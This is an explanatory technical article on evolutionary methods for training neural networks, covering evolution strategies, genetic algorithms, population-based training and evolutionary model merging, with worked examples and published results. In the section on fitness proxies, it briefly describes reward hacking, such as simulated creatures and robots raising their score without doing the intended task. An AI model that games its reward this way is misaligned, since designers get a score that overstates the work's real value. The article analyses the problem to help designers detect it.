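# Evolutionary training of neural networks and the reliability of fitness signals

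## How evolution trains a network and what a fitness score stands for

Evolutionary methods set the weights of a neural network by making many slightly different copies of it, scoring each copy on a task, and building the next round of copies from the ones that scored well. The score is called the *fitness*, and the rule that produces it is the *fitness function*. Most neural networks are instead trained by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the network's error. Evolutionary methods don't need that calculation, so engineers can use them when the measure of success can't be differentiated, for example to train robots in a physics simulator, game-playing programs and, since 2025, language models with billions of weights.

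The designers of such a system guide the search only through the score. Anything they wanted but left out of the score has no effect on which networks survive, so the trained network can be no more trustworthy than the score.

### One generation

Suppose a small network drives a simulated robot with twelve joint sensors and four motors. The network takes in twelve sensor readings, passes them through eight hidden units, and outputs four motor commands. Counting connections and offsets, it has 140 adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*, which together form a vector θ of dimension d = 140. A network that chooses actions is called a *policy*. The term also covers a language model, whose actions are the pieces of text it produces. The designers want the robot to walk, so they score it by the distance it travels in twenty seconds.

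The program begins with some θ, perhaps random, and makes a hundred offspring by adding small random numbers to every weight. Each offspring has weights θ + σε, where ε is a fresh vector of random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. These hundred networks are the *population*. Each network drives the robot for twenty seconds, and the program records how many metres it covers. Most fall over immediately, but a few shuffle forward. The program keeps the ten that went furthest, makes a hundred new offspring from them, and starts again. Each round is a *generation*, and a run may take hundreds or thousands. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes the same cycle of variation, evaluation and selection as common to evolutionary methods in general.

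The methods differ mostly in how they select. A genetic algorithm keeps the best individuals and makes new ones from them by mutation and sometimes by mixing two parents. An evolution strategy, in the form now common for large networks, keeps a single central θ and moves it towards the perturbations that scored well, so no individual offspring has to survive or even improve on its parent. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, report language-model runs in which, for nearly all of training, every offspring scored below its parent while the parent kept getting better. The offspring's scores still differed enough to show which way to move θ. The loop requires some variation in score across the population. If all hundred robots fall immediately and score zero, their scores provide no information about how to improve.

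### What backpropagation and reinforcement learning do instead

If the designers had a table of the correct motor commands for every sensor reading, they could define a loss, such as the squared difference between the network's commands and the correct ones. Every step from a weight to that loss would be a known, smooth function, so the chain rule would give the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the 140 weights in a single backward pass, whereas one evaluation by distance gives one number for the whole network. Backpropagation is the obvious choice when a differentiable loss exists.

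Backpropagation cannot compute the gradient of distance walked, because the distance depends on how the motors, the floor and gravity turn motor commands into movement, and the training program has no formula for them that it can differentiate. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about the return, which is the total reward of an episode. The return depends on the actions, and the actions depend on the network's parameters θ, but algorithms like backpropagation cannot compute the gradient without access to the rules by which the environment changes state. If the actions are discrete, the return may also jump as θ changes, so that the gradient does not exist at some points.

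Reinforcement learning (RL) by policy gradients gets round this by adding randomness to the actions. The network outputs probabilities, the program draws an action from them at each step, and at the end of the episode it raises the probability of the actions taken in proportion to the return R. The formula is

∇ E[R] = E[ R · ∇ log p(a; θ) ],

where p(a; θ) is the probability that the policy assigns to the sequence of actions a. Backpropagation still does its work here, but only inside the network, on log p. The environment contributes a bare number that multiplies the result. Evolution strategies apply the same trick one level up. They add the noise to the weights, once, before the episode begins, and p becomes the probability of drawing a particular perturbed weight vector. For normally distributed noise the gradient of that log-probability is the noise vector ε divided by σ, so the backward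 pass disappears altogether.

The better place to add the noise depends on the task. A robot that makes fifty decisions a second takes a thousand actions in its twenty seconds, and log p is a sum over all of them. Salimans and colleagues show that, when the return correlates only weakly with any single action, the variance of the policy-gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps, while the corresponding term for evolution strategies does not depend on episode length. RL practitioners can reduce the variance by discounting later rewards or training a second network to predict the return, but these methods can bias the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects. Evolution strategies have a disadvantage in high dimensions because they in effect measure slopes along random directions, and the number of directions grows with d. Salimans and colleagues argue that the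 difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of weights, but their argument is about typical tasks and may not hold for every task.

In some settings a score is all there is. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a language model whose weights and internal arithmetic use only integers, where small changes of the kind calculus assumes do not exist. They also list tasks in which a language model gets a reward only for its final answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives a subtler case. There the aim is agreement between a model's answer to a question and its separate answer about its own knowledge, and since the two come from independent inputs, ordinary training on one example at a time has no loss for the pair. An evolutionary method scores the pair and proceeds. (A policy gradient could in principle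 weight both answers by the joint score too, so this case tells against an ordinary loss more than against RL.)

### From the 1960s to language models

Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and their co-workers developed evolution strategies in the 1960s and 1970s for engineering and numerical problems. According to Dailey and colleagues, the original version compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. Researchers began applying evolutionary methods to neural networks at the end of the 1980s. Harp, Samad and Guha used a genetic algorithm to design the structure of a network. They contrasted their work with that of Davis and Whitley in 1988, who had largely confined the algorithm to setting the weights of a network with a fixed structure. Montana and Davis (1989), in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms*, also evolved the weights of a fixed network,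 using a sonar-image task, and claimed an improvement over backpropagation. It remained controversial whether that advantage held in general, and backpropagation became the standard method.

Parallel hardware contributed a good deal to the 2017 revival. Salimans and colleagues, at OpenAI, spread the evaluations over 1,440 parallel workers and trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On Atari games, an hour of training beat the published one-day results of a leading RL method on 23 games and fell short on 28, using three to ten times as much data. For some years afterwards, the networks had a few million weights or fewer. Then *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied an evolution strategy to all the weights of language models with up to eight billion parameters, using a population of only 30. Thirty scores per generation is very little information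 for adjusting billions of weights, and each score has to represent everything the designers want. Within months of that paper, Sarkar and colleagues used populations of more than a million to train a small language model from scratch. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) tested refinements of Sarkar and colleagues' method on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### What the score stands for

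The designers of the walking robot want it to walk steadily to where they send it, on the floors it will encounter, without damaging itself or the furniture. This is the *intended objective*, U(θ). The distance the robot covers in twenty seconds is a *proxy* for that objective, a quantity that a program can measure and optimise in its place. The fitness function F(θ) is the average distance a given network covers over repeated evaluations, and the *measured fitness* is the distance it covers in a single evaluation.

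Fitness scores are usually proxies. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that even classification accuracy is nearly always a proxy. For example, a bank that trains a model to predict creditworthiness wants efficient loans that respect legal and moral norms, and accuracy on past data measures only part of that. When no simple measurement is adequate, designers can collect human ratings and train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how people would rate a behaviour, and use its prediction as the score. People might watch videos of a few hundred gaits, and the reward model would then rate the next hundred thousand. The predicted rating is still a proxy, and the reward model introduces errors of its own.

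Lehman distinguishes two ways a fitness function can be incomplete. A *negative side effect* occurs when behaviour meets the goal but causes damage that the score doesn't penalize, as when a robot reaches its destination but knocks over a vase. *Reward hacking* occurs when behaviour raises the score without meeting the goal, as when Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for forward motion and got tall bodies that toppled forward. In both cases, the score exceeds the behaviour's value to the designers.

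### Four parts of one number

To say how much a score exceeds the behaviour's worth, and why, it helps to split the number up. Let a test case be one particular floor, with its own slope and grip, and suppose each evaluation uses four of them. Then

measured fitness = U(θ) + systematic error + test-case error + noise.

The *systematic error* is the network's average distance over all the floors it might ever meet, minus U(θ). The *test-case error* is its average distance over the four chosen floors, minus its average over all floors. The *noise* is the result of this particular evaluation, minus the average result of many evaluations on the same four floors. Adding the three errors cancels the intermediate averages, so the equation holds exactly, provided that U is on the same scale as the score (here, metres of useful walking). F(θ) contains the test-case error as long as the four floors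 stay fixed. If the program draws new floors for every evaluation, that error changes from one evaluation to the next and becomes part of the noise.

JCGM, the international committee that standardises measurement terms, makes the same basic distinction in its vocabulary. Across repeated measurements, systematic error stays constant or varies predictably, while random error varies unpredictably and is generally assumed to have an expected value of zero. The test-case error can be either kind, depending on whether the cases change.

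Suppose a network scores 12 metres. Of these, 7 come from the kind of walking the designers want. Another 3 come from hurling itself forward in the last second, which counts as distance but is useless as walking. The four floors happen to slope slightly downhill, which adds 1.5 metres with this gait, and a lucky bounce adds the remaining 0.5.

| Part of the score | One evaluation | Many evaluations, same four floors | Many evaluations, many fresh floors |
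|---|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Systematic error (the final lunge) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Test-case error (downhill floors) | 1.5 | 1.5 | near 0 |
| Noise (the bounce) | 0.5 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Average score | 12.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |

Repetition works on the noise at a known rate. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, a survey of evolutionary search with unreliable scores, give the standard result that averaging n evaluations divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, so sixteen runs cut it to a quarter. For a network chosen before the test, with k floors drawn at random and n runs on each, the expected squared error of the average score is

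b² + τ²/k + s²/(nk),

where b is the systematic error, τ² the variance between floors and s² the variance between runs on one floor. More runs shrink only the last term. More floors shrink the last two. Neither n nor k appears in b², because b is the gap between the true average distance and the intended objective, and further sampling only locates the true average distance more precisely.

A score with no noise can still be badly wrong. Qiu and colleagues had each language model always choose its most probable next word, which makes the evaluation deterministic, so repeating it on the same prompts should give the same score. This removes the noise from random wording, but the prompts may still be unrepresentative. Lehman notes that experiments in evolutionary robotics often test a robot in the same situations it evolved in, so the error from the choice of test cases goes undetected.

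Reducing the systematic error requires information from outside the score. Jin and Branke discuss a similar case, in which engineers replace a computationally demanding simulation with a faster approximate model. The model makes the same mistake each time it evaluates the same design, so repeating the evaluation doesn't reduce the error. Their remedy is to use the true fitness function for some of the evaluations. The robot's designers have no true fitness function to use. They can watch the gait, try the machine on a real floor or rewrite the score to subtract the lunge, but each option takes human attention and depends on somebody noticing the problem.

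An equal error in every score does not affect selection by rank, since adding 3 metres to all hundred robots' scores leaves their order unchanged. Errors that differ between networks can change the order. For example, the lunging robot is worth 7 metres but scores 10 in the long run, while a steady walker is worth 8.5 and scores 8.5. The steady walker sometimes wins in a single noisy trial, but it always loses when both are scored over enough runs on fresh floors.

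## Genetic algorithms and population-based training

A genetic algorithm uses fitness scores only to rank networks and decide which ones have offspring. Researchers have applied this kind of selection to network weights, to the hyperparameters of networks trained by gradient descent, and to recipes for combining trained language models. The score controls much more in some of these uses than in others.

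### One generation worked by hand

In outline, a genetic algorithm for weights runs like this:

```
make N random weight vectors
repeat for each generation:
    run every network and record its measured fitness
    keep the T best networks as parents
    copy the best network, unchanged, into the next population
    repeat N − 1 times:
        pick a parent θ at random
        (optional crossover: pick a second parent, mix the two vectors)
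        draw fresh normal noise ε
        add θ + σε to the next population
return the best network found
```

Keeping the T best is *truncation selection*, the unchanged copy is *elitism*, and the added noise is *Gaussian mutation*.

A network with four weights is small enough to follow on paper. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output, and its task is to output the size of x whatever the sign. Each hidden unit multiplies x by an incoming weight w, replaces a negative result with zero, and passes what remains to the output through an outgoing weight v:

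y(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x).

The vector θ is (w₁, v₁, w₂, v₂). The program tests the network on x = 1 and x = −1. The correct output is 1 for both, and the score is 2 − |y(1) − 1| − |y(−1) − 1|. A perfect network scores 2, and a network that always outputs zero scores 0. The example uses a population of N = 4, with T = 2 parents and σ = 0.2.

| Network | Origin | Weights (w₁, v₁, w₂, v₂) | y(1) | y(−1) | Score |
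|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | random | (0.8, 0.5, −0.6, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B | random | (0.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| C | random | (−0.7, 0.6, −0.3, −0.5) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| D | random | (0.6, −0.8, −0.5, 0.4) | −0.48 | 0.20 | −0.28 |
| A1 | A + (0.2, 0.3, −0.1, −0.1) | (1.0, 0.8, −0.7, 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| A2 | A + (−0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.3, −0.4, 0.6) | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
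| B1 | B + (0.1, −0.1, −0.3, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.8, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |

A and B become the parents. The next population consists of A, two mutated copies of A and one mutated copy of B, and the best score rises from 0.70 to 1.08. A1 is better than its parent on positive inputs and slightly worse on negative ones (0.28 against 0.30). Selection acts on the whole vector, so it keeps both changes. In the following round the two best networks are A1 and A, so every later network descends from A.

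Tournament selection is less strict than truncation. The program draws two networks at random and makes the higher-scoring one a parent. Among the first four networks, A would win half of the draws, B a third and C a sixth, whereas truncation gives C no chance. Both methods use only the order of the scores, so A would have the same chance of becoming a parent if it had beaten B by 17 points instead of 0.17.

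Elitism guarantees that the best score never falls, as long as scores have no noise. Even if all three offspring had been worse than A, A would still be in the population. When scores are noisy, the network copied unchanged may have scored well only by luck.

### Why crossing two good networks often gives a bad one

Crossover is supposed to combine the strengths of two parents. One-point crossover, which *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems* (2010) describes as the simplest kind, cuts both parents' lists of weights at the same place and joins the front of one to the back of the other. Uniform crossover takes each weight from either parent at random, and arithmetic crossover averages the two parents' weights.

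P = (1, 1, −1, 1) and Q = (−1, 1, 1, 1) are both perfect solutions to the four-weight task. In P, the first hidden unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. In Q, the roles are reversed. The two networks compute the same function, and both score 2. Crossover between the hidden units produces the children (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). The first outputs 2 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1, the second outputs 0 for x = 1 and 2 for x = −1, and both score 0. Averaging the parents gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which outputs 0 for every input and also scores 0.

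The same thing happens in any network with a hidden layer, because reordering the hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. Ten units have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so each solution has that many equivalent weight vectors. If two parents found their solutions independently, one parent's order is effectively random relative to the other's. A random reordering leaves one item in its place on average, however many items there are, so two ten-unit parents would match in about one unit. Researchers call this the *permutation problem* or the *competing conventions* problem. Uriot and Izzo (2020) point out in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* that with D hidden layers of n units each, the number of equivalent vectors is (n!)^D.

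Uriot and Izzo also measured how much accuracy networks lose when averaged. They trained 400 networks by gradient descent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, starting each from different random weights, and then averaged the weights in 200 pairs. The parents classified about 40% of images correctly, while the plain averages got 10%, no better than guessing. The researchers then compared how the units of each pair responded to the same images, reordered one parent so that similar units lined up, and averaged again. Accuracy rose to 25%, still well below the parents'. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, the best matching method almost eliminated the drop in accuracy. Alignment evidently preserves part of what the parents learned. The experiment tested crossover outside any evolutionary run, so it doesn't show whether aligned crossover would speed up a search.

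The problem is smaller when the two parent networks are closely related. In the worked example, every surviving network descends from A, and small mutations don't reorder hidden units, so crossing two of A's descendants would do little harm. It would also achieve less, because close relatives have fewer differences to combine.

Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, used ancestry to match the parts of two parent networks. Their algorithm, NEAT, evolves a network's structure as well as its weights, which makes matching even harder because the parents may have different numbers of units and connections. NEAT starts with inputs wired directly to outputs and adds units and connections by mutation. Each new connection gets a serial number that its descendants keep, and when two networks cross, the program lines up their connections by these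 numbers. If one parent has connections 1, 2, 3 and 5 and the other has 1, 2 and 4, the program matches connections 1 and 2 but doesn't pair 3 with 4 just because both are third in the list. The comparison is quick and needs no analysis of what the units do. It can miss some matches, since two units that arose separately may do the same job even though their connections have different numbers.

Adding a connection to a network usually lowers its score until mutation has adjusted the connection's weight, and selection may remove the network before then. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species and makes the members of each species share fitness, dividing each network's score by the size of its species. If twenty similar networks score 10 each and a lone newcomer with an unusual structure scores 4, the twenty end up with 0.5 each and the newcomer keeps its 4. This weakens the link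 between raw score and survival by design, because the raw score of an unfinished network is a poor guide to how well it could perform after further evolution.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on pole balancing, in which a network moves a cart to keep poles upright. NEAT was 25 times faster than an earlier method that evolved structure and five times faster than the best method with a fixed structure. Removing any one of its components made it worse. These were small control networks, so the results are weak evidence about networks with millions of weights. Later researchers addressed the same problem in designing larger networks. *Shortest Edit Path Crossover* (2022) treats each design as a graph, finds the shortest list of edits that turns one parent into the other, and uses that list to build a child that keeps whatever the parents share.

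Other researchers dropped crossover and relied on mutation alone. That was the choice behind the best-known large genetic algorithm for weights.

### Four million weights by mutation alone

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a genetic algorithm could train networks of the size then usual in deep reinforcement learning. Many researchers had assumed it could not. The team at Uber AI Labs evolved networks with over four million weights to play Atari games from the screen image, using the procedure in the pseudocode without crossover. Each generation had 1,000 offspring plus one elite. The 20 best became parents, and the mutation size was σ = 0.002.

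Storing and sending a thousand such networks would have been slow, so the team stored each network's history as a list of random seeds. A seed is the number from which a computer generates its random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. One seed for the initial weights and one for each mutation are therefore enough to rebuild a network exactly. After 300 generations, the list of 28-bit seeds takes about one kilobyte, while four million weights at four bytes each take 16 megabytes. This method compressed the final Atari networks by factors of 8,000 to 50,000. It works only for networks evolved this way, since an arbitrary weight vector has no such history.

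Atari scores vary from one episode to the next, so the highest of a thousand single-episode scores is probably partly luck (the winner's curse). To choose the elite, Such and colleagues ran the ten leading candidates on 30 more episodes each and took the one with the highest average. By the formula for repeated evaluations, averaging over 30 episodes cuts the noise in each candidate's score by a factor of about 5.5. They selected the other parents on a single episode each. For the published results, they took the highest-scoring elite of each run, played it on 200 new episodes, and reported the median of five runs.

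They compared the result with evolution strategies and two gradient-based RL methods, DQN and A3C, on 13 games. DQN trains a network to predict the future reward of each action, and A3C is a policy-gradient method. They also tried random search, which draws networks from the same starting distribution, never mutates them, and keeps the best.

| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategies | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
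|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 649 | 714 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |

Of the four trained methods, A3C had the best score on four of the 13 games, and the others had the best score on three each. The genetic algorithm beat each of the other three on six games and lost on seven. Given six times as many frames, it beat DQN and A3C on seven games each and evolution strategies on eight. The genetic algorithm was also fast, taking about four hours on one desktop machine, compared with seven to ten days for DQN.

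The comparison is loose. DQN had a fifth as many frames of play, A3C's scores came from a different kind of starting position, and the published results for the other methods had no error bars. Such and colleagues chose their settings by trying 36 combinations on six of the 13 games. They concluded that the methods perform roughly alike, each doing well on different games.

Random search also did well, which makes the result harder to interpret. It beat DQN on three games, evolution strategies on three and A3C on six. It found a Frostbite network that jumped between moving ice floes, built an igloo block by block, and went inside to collect the reward. The network scored 3,620 in that episode and a median of 3,170 in 200 others, so it had not just found a sequence of moves that worked from one particular start. On Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score in its first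 generation, when the population was still a thousand random networks. Some of these games were evidently easier than they had seemed from the published RL scores, with many good networks close to where the search began. Selection still helped, because the genetic algorithm scored higher than random search on every game, and the difference was statistically significant on nine.

The genetic algorithm did less well at making a simulated humanoid walk. With a network of about 167,000 weights and a population of 12,500, it needed around 1,500 generations to reach the score that counts as solving the task, while evolution strategies needed around 100. Such and colleagues couldn't explain the gap, but noted that earlier genetic algorithms had done well on robot control. Their results don't support a general ranking of the two methods.

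### Gradient descent for the weights, selection for the settings

Population-based training (PBT) tunes a network's *hyperparameters* while gradient descent mostly trains the weights. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers normally fix before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each gradient step. A poor choice can ruin a training run, and the best value often changes during training.

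Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained between 10 and 80 copies of a network in parallel, each with its own random weights and hyperparameters. Each copy repeats a cycle:

1. It trains by gradient descent for a set number of steps.
2. The program measures its performance.
3. If the copy ranks in the bottom 20%, it takes over the weights and hyperparameters of a random copy from the top 20%.
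4. The program multiplies each of the new hyperparameters by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training resumes.

For example, a copy that performs poorly with a learning rate of 0.01 might receive the weights of a successful copy whose rate is 0.001, then continue training at 0.0008 or 0.0012. The researchers also tried a tournament version, which compares each copy with one other chosen at random, and a version that replaces a copy only when a statistical test on the last ten episodes indicates that the other copy performed better.

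The evolutionary part of population-based training is copying networks and perturbing their settings. Gradient descent supplies nearly all the variation in the weights, and a successful network passes on what it has learned when it is copied, which a biological parent cannot do through its genes. The fitness score determines which partly trained networks continue and with which settings. It does not directly affect the gradient, so it can be a quantity that gradient descent could not use.

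A small example from Jaderberg and colleagues shows what this buys. The true aim is to maximise

Q(θ) = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²),

but the gradient is available only for the surrogate 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), where h₀ and h₁ are hyperparameters. Two workers start at θ = (0.9, 0.9). One has h = (1, 0) and so reduces only θ₀, while the other has h = (0, 1) and reduces only θ₁. Left alone, each stops with one coordinate still at 0.9 and a true score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. In PBT the weaker worker copies the stronger one's solution every four steps and slightly perturbs its own direction of training. The pair then reaches the maximum of 1.2, and most of the gain comes from the copying.

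In this example Q is exactly what the designers want, but in practice it is another proxy. Selection can correct a flaw in the training loss only when the selection score doesn't share that flaw. In the translation experiment, gradient descent minimised an ordinary training loss, while selection used BLEU, a separate measure of overlap with human translations that can't usually serve as a training loss. BLEU rose from 23.71 to 24.23 on the sentences used for selection and from 22.30 to 22.65 on a separate test set, so the test gain was about two thirds as large as the selection gain. The baseline had already been extensively tuned by hand, so even a small improvement matters.

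In the reinforcement-learning experiments, selection and gradient descent both used the game's reward, so PBT offered no independent check on that reward. Compared with training the same number of workers with random hyperparameters, PBT raised average performance from 93% to 106% of the human level on a set of three-dimensional tasks, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on small StarCraft II tasks. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to luck in exploration, because when an agent happens on a good strategy, PBT soon copies its weights across the population.

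They also found that copying both weights and hyperparameters helped more than copying either alone. Training with the final hyperparameters from the start did worse than PBT, so the gradual change in hyperparameters mattered as well as their final values. Populations of ten or fewer gave poorer and more erratic results, because the method is greedy and a small population soon consists of near-copies. Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, later rebuilt PBT as a service that makes no assumptions about the model or its loss, and used it on a speech-generating network.

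### Merging finished language models

Evolution can also begin after gradient descent has finished. Thousands of openly available language models are *fine-tunes*, versions of a shared base model that somebody has trained further for one purpose. A *merge* combines several of them with no further gradient training. In the simplest method for fine-tunes of one base, the difference between each fine-tune's weights and the base's weights forms a task vector τₖ = θₖ − θ_base, and the merged model is

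θ_new = θ_base + Σ λₖτₖ,

where λₖ sets how much of model k goes in. This is crossover in all but name, and shared ancestry is a likely reason why it works. The fine-tunes started from the same weights, so their units are still largely in the same order.

Hobbyists had been choosing the λₖ by intuition. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used an evolutionary search instead. They took one Japanese language model and two English mathematics models, all with seven billion weights and descended from the same base, and looked for a merge that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. Each source model had two adjustable numbers, its weight in the mixture and the fraction of its changes to keep. The search therefore covered six numbers, and a fixed rule determined the merged model's seven billion weights from them. The algorithm was CMA-ES,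 an evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its random noise as it goes. The team's formula gives a population of only nine for six numbers, and the search tried 1,000 merges in all.

The team also searched over paths through the source models' layers, leaving each layer's weights unchanged. The merged model might run through some layers of one source, jump to another source, and return. Repeating the layers of two 32-layer models three times gives 192 slots, each of which the search can switch on or off, so there are 2¹⁹² possible paths. The search also evolves scaling factors for the jumps, because a layer may receive signals of a size it never received in its original model.

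Fitness was the share of 1,069 primary-school mathematics problems, translated into Japanese, that a merged model answered correctly. An answer counted only if its last number was right and its reasoning was in Japanese. The team took the problems from the test portion of the original English collection because the source models had already been trained on the training portion, which made scores on it inaccurate. They kept another 250 problems for the final test.

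| Model | Mathematics in Japanese (%) | General Japanese benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese source model | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics source models | 18.4 and 30.0 | 60.1 and 56.5 |
| Merge of all three, standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tune of one source on the same 1,069 problems | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Evolved mixture of weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved layer path | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Evolved mixture, then layer path | 55.2 | 66.2 |

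The merge with standard settings is the fairest baseline for judging the search, because it used the same three models and merging method. Tuning six numbers raised the score by 17 points, or 42 of the 250 problems. Adding a layer path gained another eight problems, which could be chance. The comparison with fine-tuning somewhat favours merging, since each fine-tuned model started from one source model and the merge drew on all three.

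Much of the improvement probably lies in language more than in mathematics. One of the mathematics models solves 83.2% of the problems in the English collection, yet scored 18.4% here. Akiba and colleagues examined a larger merge and found that the mathematics source had sometimes reasoned correctly but in English, which scored nothing because the designers had required answers in Japanese. The merged model gave the same kind of answer in Japanese. On tasks outside the score, the evolved mixture improved on several in Japanese but fell from 72.1 to 65.7 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The team also saw some logically incoherent answers, which they attribute to the source models.

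A search over only six numbers has little room to overfit 1,069 problems. Akiba and colleagues tried separate settings for different groups of layers and saw no notable improvement, which they attributed to the limited data. They were more worried about Automerger, an experiment that repeatedly merged random pairs of the top 20 models on a public leaderboard. Some of the merged models entered the leaderboard and could then be merged again. The team predicted that such merges would overfit the leaderboard's tasks.

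The scaling factors used in layer paths stopped helping when one of the source models had been fine-tuned for much longer than the others. Akiba and colleagues suspect that long training reorders a model's internal dimensions, so that a layer receives the right signals in the wrong positions. This would be another case of the permutation problem, here in a model with billions of weights.

The method spread quickly. According to Sakana AI (2024), the company where the team works, two widely used open-source packages adopted it, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in January 2025. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) later let evolution choose where to divide the parents' weights instead of fixing the groups in advance, made models compete to keep the population diverse, and paired parents by how well their strengths complement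 each other.

Other work has aimed to reduce the computation needed for scoring. Testing a thousand merges on 1,069 problems each means generating over a million answers to set six numbers. *Model Merging* (2026) identifies this evaluation as the main bottleneck, too demanding for the single-GPU machines most hobbyists use. It presents MERGE3, a method that needs less computation. Its merges of a mathematics model with language-specific models were 10–20% more accurate than standard merges in each language. Evolution may not be the best search method for so small a problem. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far to pick the next trial, finds competitive merges with far fewer evaluations, particularly when the search covers only mixing weights.

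## Evolution strategies, from small controllers to language models

An evolution strategy (ES) updates its central weight vector θ using the scores of all its networks, including the worst ones, which a genetic algorithm would discard. Bad scores are useful because they indicate directions to move θ away from. The update formula is short, and it explains much of what happened when researchers applied ES to language models.

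### The slope of an averaged score

An evolution strategy climbs the average score of a cloud of randomly perturbed copies of θ. If each copy has weights θ + σε, where ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, that average is

F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)],

which researchers call the *smoothed objective*. F itself may jump, as when a robot either clears a step or trips on it. Moving the whole cloud slightly changes only the proportion of copies that trip, so F_σ rises or falls gradually and has a slope even where F has none.

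To find that slope, write x for the weights of one copy and p(x; θ) for the normal density centred on θ. The smoothed objective is the integral of F(x)p(x; θ) over all x, and θ appears only in p. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

∇F_σ(θ) = E[F(x) · ∇ log p(x; θ)].

For the normal density, log p is −|x − θ|²/2σ² plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to θ is (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ because x − θ = σε. Therefore

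∇F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε) · ε] / σ.

Sarkar and colleagues derive the formula in the same way. The formula contains no derivative of F, so F needs only a well-defined average over the cloud. A program replaces the expectation with an average over N sampled copies and adds the result, multiplied by the learning rate α, to θ.

One weight is enough to check the formula. Let F(θ) = −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3, and start from θ = 1 with σ = 0.5. The perturbation ε = +1 gives the weight 1.5 and the score −2.25. The perturbation ε = −1 gives the weight 0.5 and the score −6.25. The estimate is the average of F·ε/σ:

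½ × [(−2.25)(+1)/0.5 + (−6.25)(−1)/0.5] = ½ × (−4.5 + 12.5) = 4.0.

The true gradient, −2(θ − 3), is also 4. With α = 0.1, the weight moves from 1 to 1.4 and the score rises from −4 to −2.56.

Either perturbation alone would have given a misleading estimate. The better copy still has a negative score, so it contributes −4.5, which points away from the solution. Subtracting the average score of −4.25 first changes the scores to +2 and −2, and each copy alone then gives 4.0. The subtraction doesn't bias the estimate, because ε averages zero, and so does a constant multiplied by ε.

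The match is exact only because ε was ±1. A pair at ±ε gives 4ε², so ±0.5 gives 1 and ±2 gives 16. The average of ε² is 1, so averaging many pairs gives the right slope. This averaging is much harder in a large network. A single score multiplies every component of ε, so the change to each weight includes the effects of the noise in all the other weights.

The noise scale σ determines how far away a change in F can be and still affect the estimate. Suppose F is 0 below θ = 0 and 1 above it, and the search is at θ = −1. With σ = 1, about one copy in six lands beyond the jump, and the smoothed objective has a slope of 0.24. With σ = 0.1, the jump is ten standard deviations away, and no realistic population contains a copy that reaches it. But a large σ also averages away narrow peaks. For language models, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*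 that too small a σ can leave the search stuck near a local optimum and too large a σ can make training collapse.

### Getting a usable estimate from few scores

*Mirrored sampling* evaluates every perturbation in both directions, as the example did, and uses the difference between the two scores:

[F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε)] · ε / 2σ.

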